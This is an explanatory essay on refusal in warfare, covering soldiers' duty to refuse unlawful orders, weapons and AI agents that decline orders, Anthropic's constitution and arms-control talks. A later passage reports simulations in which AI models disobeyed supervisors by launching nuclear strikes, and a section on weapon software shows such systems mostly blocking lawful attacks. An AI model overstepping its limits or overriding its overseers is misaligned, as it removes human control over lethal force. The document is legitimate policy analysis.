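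How reasonable a refusal is depends heavily on its timing. If a company states its limits before signing a contract, the government can buy elsewhere and voters can still argue about the policy, whereas withdrawing a service during an operation may get soldiers killed. Anthropic stated its limits in its contract and offered to help with the replacement, which makes its refusal much easier to defend than a sudden shutdown would have been. However, the Pentagon had no equivalent ready when the dispute began.

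Companies can also be replaced, which limits their ability to act as a check. A government with several willing suppliers can ignore any one of them, as the Pentagon largely ignored Google's departure from Maven. A company without competitors can stop the government, but then its executives have the unelected power that critics fear. If every supplier refused together, they would have the same power, but each would be tempted to take the contract the others had turned down, and an agreement between competitors not to sell might break competition law. Employees of these companies face a similar problem. In 2026, staff at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court while their employers were helping to replace it.

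## Can refusal be preserved by law or built into machines?

Soldiers, unlike software suppliers, have a legal duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, which are so plainly illegal that a soldier who carries one out cannot plead obedience as a defence. Lawyers and engineers have proposed building something similar into machines, but even for people the duty covers very few orders.

### What soldiers must refuse

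The best-known statement of the rule that soldiers must refuse plainly illegal orders comes from an Israeli court. In October 1956, border police in the village of Kafr Qasim, under orders to shoot anyone who broke curfew, killed nearly fifty Arab citizens who were coming home from work and hadn't heard about the curfew. The judge, Benjamin Halevy, wrote that a "black flag" flies over such an order. Some commanders in nearby villages had the same order and held their fire, so it was evidently possible to recognize at the time that the order was illegal. The court convicted eight men, and all of them were free by 1960.

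American military law presumes that orders are lawful. The Manual for Courts-Martial makes an exception for a "patently illegal order", such as an order to commit a crime, as the free-speech organisation FIRE points out. Few illegal orders are that obvious. When an order's legality is less clear, a soldier who refuses it risks his career, because a military judge may later rule that it was lawful. Michael New, an army medic, received a bad-conduct discharge in 1996 after he refused to wear United Nations insignia on a deployment to Macedonia and a judge ruled that the order was lawful.

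A soldier who obeys an illegal order usually has a defence if the illegality wasn't obvious, so a soldier in doubt is safer obeying. Armies want this, because they couldn't fight if every private first decided whether his orders were legal. The duty to refuse illegal orders also doesn't protect a soldier who thinks an order is lawful but suicidal. The French mutineers of 1917 and most of the Ukrainian soldiers who went absent without leave had no legal right to refuse.

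Most American troops seem to know that they have a duty to refuse unlawful orders. Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 of them in June 2025, and only 9 per cent said they would obey any order. Applying that duty is harder. At My Lai in 1968, several American soldiers refused to shoot Vietnamese villagers, but enough others obeyed to kill at least 347 people. The army convicted one man, Lieutenant William Calley, who served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest.

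### A senator's reminder

Since November 2025 Americans have been arguing about whether a retired officer may remind troops of this duty. That month Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democratic members of Congress released a video in which Kelly told the armed forces, "You can refuse illegal orders." President Trump called the video seditious and wanted the lawmakers put on trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Leans to Mark Kelly Free-Speech Claim in Hegseth Fight*. The six didn't specify which orders they meant, as Good Morning America (2026) notes. But American forces were then attacking suspected drug boats in the Caribbean, and Trump had sent the National Guard into several American cities.

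In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings that could have cut his retirement rank and pay. The Pulse of NH's *Judge says Pentagon ‘trampled on’ Sen. Kelly’s First Amendment rights* (2026) mentions that an attempt to indict him also failed before a grand jury. Kunzelman and Cappelletti (2026) report in *Judge blocks Pentagon from punishing Sen. Mark Kelly for call to resist* that on 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly and held that it had violated his right to free speech.

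The ruling protects retired officers who talk about refusal but does little for a serving soldier who refuses. Leon said that Hegseth might have had an argument for punishing an officer on active duty, according to The Washington Times (2026). The government appealed, and its lawyer told the appeals court that retired officers who reject the obligations of military membership must give up the benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reports that the government also argued that Kelly's later criticism of military decisions supported its view that he had been encouraging troops to disobey lawful orders. The appeal was still pending in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

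A sergeant who watched the Pentagon pursue Senator Kelly merely for stating the law could reasonably conclude that acting on it would be even riskier.

### When no soldier receives the order

The duty to refuse applies to a person who receives an order and can see that it is criminal. Suppose an army enforced a curfew like Kafr Qasim's with armed drones. If a commander tells an officer to program them to kill anyone outdoors after five o'clock, the order is manifestly unlawful and the officer must refuse it. But he may be the only person who receives it, whereas at Kafr Qasim every policeman with a gun had a chance to refuse. If he complies, the drones can kill villagers on their way home without anyone making another decision.

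The duty is weaker still if the order is vaguer. Suppose the commander tells an operator to launch drones that attack "hostile behaviour", which their software has learned to recognise from thousands of videos. If the software classifies hurrying home in the dark as hostile, the drones still kill the villagers, but the order to launch looks lawful. The operator can't refuse to take part in the killing because he can't foresee it. The engineers who trained the software might have noticed the problem, but nobody gave them an order to kill that they could refuse.

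### Sparing a lawful target

Soldiers also sometimes decline to kill people whom they could lawfully kill. Shany and Shereshevsky argue in *Programmed to Obey* (2025) that autonomous weapons would remove this freedom, and they consider this a reason to object to the weapons even if the weapons follow the law better than soldiers do. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell could lawfully have shot a half-dressed enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. He held his fire because the man no longer seemed like a "Fascist" to him. An autonomous weapon would systematically use force to the full extent that the law allows.

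The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that anyone who counts soldiers' mercy must also count the times they deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that their argument is about choice more than compassion. As long as a person might decide not to shoot, for whatever reason, the outcome isn't fixed. They therefore want a person to be able to intervene during the attack, not only to decide whether to launch it.

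Engineers could program a weapon to spare half-dressed soldiers, and it might spare more of them than people do. Shany and Shereshevsky would presumably object that the weapon was still following a rule. Someone who cares mainly about the number of survivors has little reason to accept that objection.

International law didn't oblige Orwell to shoot, but in most armies a soldier who ignores a direct order to fire on a lawful target can face a court martial. Keeping humans in control of weapons therefore preserves the chance of mercy mainly when no superior is giving a direct order or checking who fired.

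### Weapons that decline orders

Some weapons could themselves decline to attack. Holland Michel's *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* describes a machine as refusing when it rejects or deviates from an instruction in order to serve a higher goal. For example, a missile might abandon its attack because it detects a crowd of civilians near the target. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they can't refuse an illegal order, which implies that weapons that could would be less objectionable.

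An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* describes a dilemma for governments. A weapon that can refuse orders may protect civilians, but governments have promised to keep their weapons under human control, and a commander doesn't fully control a weapon that can refuse an order.

The conflict is milder if the software can only block attacks, so that a weapon fires only when a person orders it to and the software allows it. The software then can't kill anyone unless a person decided to attack them. But people can still die if it blocks an attack that would have stopped a tank from overrunning the commander's troops.

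Mistaken refusals could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose commanders order 1,000 lawful attacks and ten unlawful ones, and the software blocks 5 per cent of the lawful attacks and 90 per cent of the unlawful ones. It would block 50 lawful attacks and nine unlawful ones, so about 85 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes. Commanders would soon demand an override and get used to using it. If every commander has the override, the software can't stop one who intends to commit a crime. Reserving it for senior commanders would let the software restrain their subordinates, but not the senior commanders themselves.

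Errors are hard to avoid because the law forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and a missile may lack the information to judge how much a bridge matters to next week's offensive. An enemy could also supply false inputs by painting red crosses on its ammunition trucks. That would fool some soldiers too, but a trick that works on one copy of the software will probably work on all of them.

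Holland Michel worries instead that an officer whose weapon stops him from committing a crime hasn't chosen to follow the law, and that he exercises less legal judgement as the machine takes over more of it. Whether he chose to comply probably wouldn't matter to the civilians he would have killed, but it could matter in the long run if officers stop examining their orders because they expect the weapon to catch mistakes. Courts could discourage this by treating a blocked attack as an attempted crime if the officer intended one, since the weapon's records would show what he had ordered.

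### AI that puts the law before its user

More capable AI could refuse many orders besides orders to fire weapons. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, to obey the law even when their users want them to break it. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman" and are especially concerned about governments using henchmen. A ruler trying to seize power with fewer willing people would find a henchman more useful than an agent that checks whether his orders are legal.

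A law-following agent still has to decide what the law is. Many legal scholars considered the American attacks on suspected drug boats illegal, but the Justice Department reportedly wrote a classified opinion that the attacks were lawful. An agent that deferred to the government's lawyers would have helped with the attacks, while one that deferred to those scholars would have overruled an elected government on a disputed question. Soldiers face the same problem but resolve it in different ways, whereas a thousand copies of one agent would probably all resolve it the same way.

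The agent also depends on what its users tell it. A ruler could falsely claim that terrorists had seized parliament. Soldiers sent to storm the building might recognise the legislators inside, but an agent planning the operation from a data centre might receive only the false report. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law. From March 1933 Hitler's cabinet could pass laws without parliament, so AI that strictly followed German law would have done little to stop him.

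Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, goes beyond the law on refusal. The January 2026 version says that seizing power has historically required "many human hands", including those of soldiers and officials, and warns that replacing them with AI could remove a check. It asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts and elections can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly. Hitler's rule by decree would fail the second test because neither courts nor elections could restrain him, even though German law allowed it.

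This broader standard leaves more room for disagreement. A president's supporters and opponents may well differ on whether he is seizing power by sending troops into a city. Anthropic, a private company, can also rewrite the document. It covers the company's general-access models but not necessarily its specialised ones. Plotters could get around the standard by dividing a coup into tasks that look harmless, such as scheduling lorries and drafting a press release.

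Training may not produce the intended behaviour either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations in which AI models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. These were only simulations, but they give reason not to assume that a disobedient AI will be more restrained than its users. A government can also treat refusal as a defect and buy another model, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude.

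### What Petrov knew

Some good decisions depend on a person doubting the procedure. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. His instructions were to report the warning up the chain of command as an attack, but he reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

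Petrov wasn't refusing an order to fire, and his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. But they would have had only minutes, and relations with the United States had badly worsened after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new warning system, and ground radar showed nothing. Even so, he later said he had put the odds that the attack was real at about fifty-fifty.

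His doubts were reasonable. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000 and a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights, there would be one real alarm and about 100 false ones, so any given alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

Engineers could program this calculation into a machine, but they would have to supply the rate of false alarms. If they believed that the system raised a false alarm only once every 10 million nights, the calculation would put the probability of a real attack at 99 per cent. The designers of the Soviet system evidently hadn't allowed for the clouds, so a machine programmed with their assumptions would have repeated the error.

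Petrov's decision is a good argument for letting someone question a machine's inputs, but it doesn't prove that people usually judge better than machines. Another officer might have followed the procedure that night, and the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected correct information from a computer.

### Rules that keep people necessary

A country can also organise its forces so that nobody can carry out an unlawful order alone. American nuclear missile crews need two officers to turn their keys together, although the president alone can order the launch.

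Requiring several people to approve an attack makes refusal more likely, but it also means that more lawful attacks are blocked. If each approver would block an unlawful attack 40 per cent of the time, three approvers deciding independently would block it 78 per cent of the time. If each also mistakenly blocked 5 per cent of lawful attacks, the three together would block 14 per cent of them. The benefit shrinks if one commander picks all three approvers, or if they all see the same false information.

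Dividing command between different bodies makes it harder for one person to choose everyone who has to agree. American governors command the National Guard in their states unless the president lawfully takes it over. In June 2025 Trump took command of 4,000 California Guard soldiers over the governor's objections and sent troops to Los Angeles. Court rulings forced the troops to leave the city in December 2025. In October 2026, sixteen months after Trump's order, a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the order was unconstitutional, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard without* (2026). The same three judges had earlier let the deployment continue.

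Machines could make such a division quicker to enforce. If armed robots wouldn't start without separate codes from the president and the governor, a dispute between them would leave the robots switched off while the courts decided. This would protect against a ruler better than programming the robots to judge whether orders are legal, because the software wouldn't have to recognise a coup. But one stubborn governor could also disable robots that the government needed in an emergency.

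Legislators can also limit what automated forces may do at home. In 2015 North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones but still allowed less lethal ones such as tear gas. In 2022 San Francisco's board of supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. Such limits needn't weaken a country's defence against foreign armies. But robots built for trench warfare could also patrol a city, so a ban on using them at home would have to restrict where the army keeps them and who can move them.

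Rules that require a minimum number of human staff would preserve the need for consent only if the machines can't work without those people. Sixty guards can't stop a fleet of robots by refusing orders if two technicians hold all the codes. Staffing rules would also be hard to justify in a country as short of soldiers as Ukraine. They make more sense for forces that guard a capital.

A ruler with a loyal legislature could repeal any of these rules, but he would have to do it before he used the machines, which would give his opponents some warning.

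### What American policy requires

The US directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 text also requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the laws of war. The government ordered officials to review this text in 2026.

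The directive requires human judgement, but it doesn't protect an operator who judges that he shouldn't launch and says so. He has only the ordinary duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and an order to launch an autonomous weapon will rarely look like one.

The directive does require a limited form of machine refusal. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. This helps against malfunctions but not against a commander whose intentions are criminal, because the rule only keeps the weapon to its users' intentions.

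Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, which gives a few more people a chance to object. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The Pentagon's leaders seem to want fewer such obstacles. In January 2026, a memorandum from Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, according to Hiebert in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

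### The talks in Geneva

International negotiators have not yet agreed on any stronger rule. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, held a review conference in Geneva. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), they gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

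The new mandate goes a little further than the previous one, which required the experts to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, since 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee a month earlier.

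The conference neither protected a person's ability to refuse nor created a binding requirement for human judgement. The experts have been discussing a requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but they were still debating what that meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Operators would keep the chance to refuse a particular killing if the requirement came to mean that a person must be able to stop each attack, but they might lose it if careful planning before launch were enough. Either way, an operator who refused could still be punished unless the legal instrument also protected him.

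The Red Cross's proposals would preserve more of that chance. The organization wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. The first ban would give operators a better idea of what they were launching and whether it was lawful. Under the second, armies would still need a person to choose each human target, and that person could decline. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block both bans.
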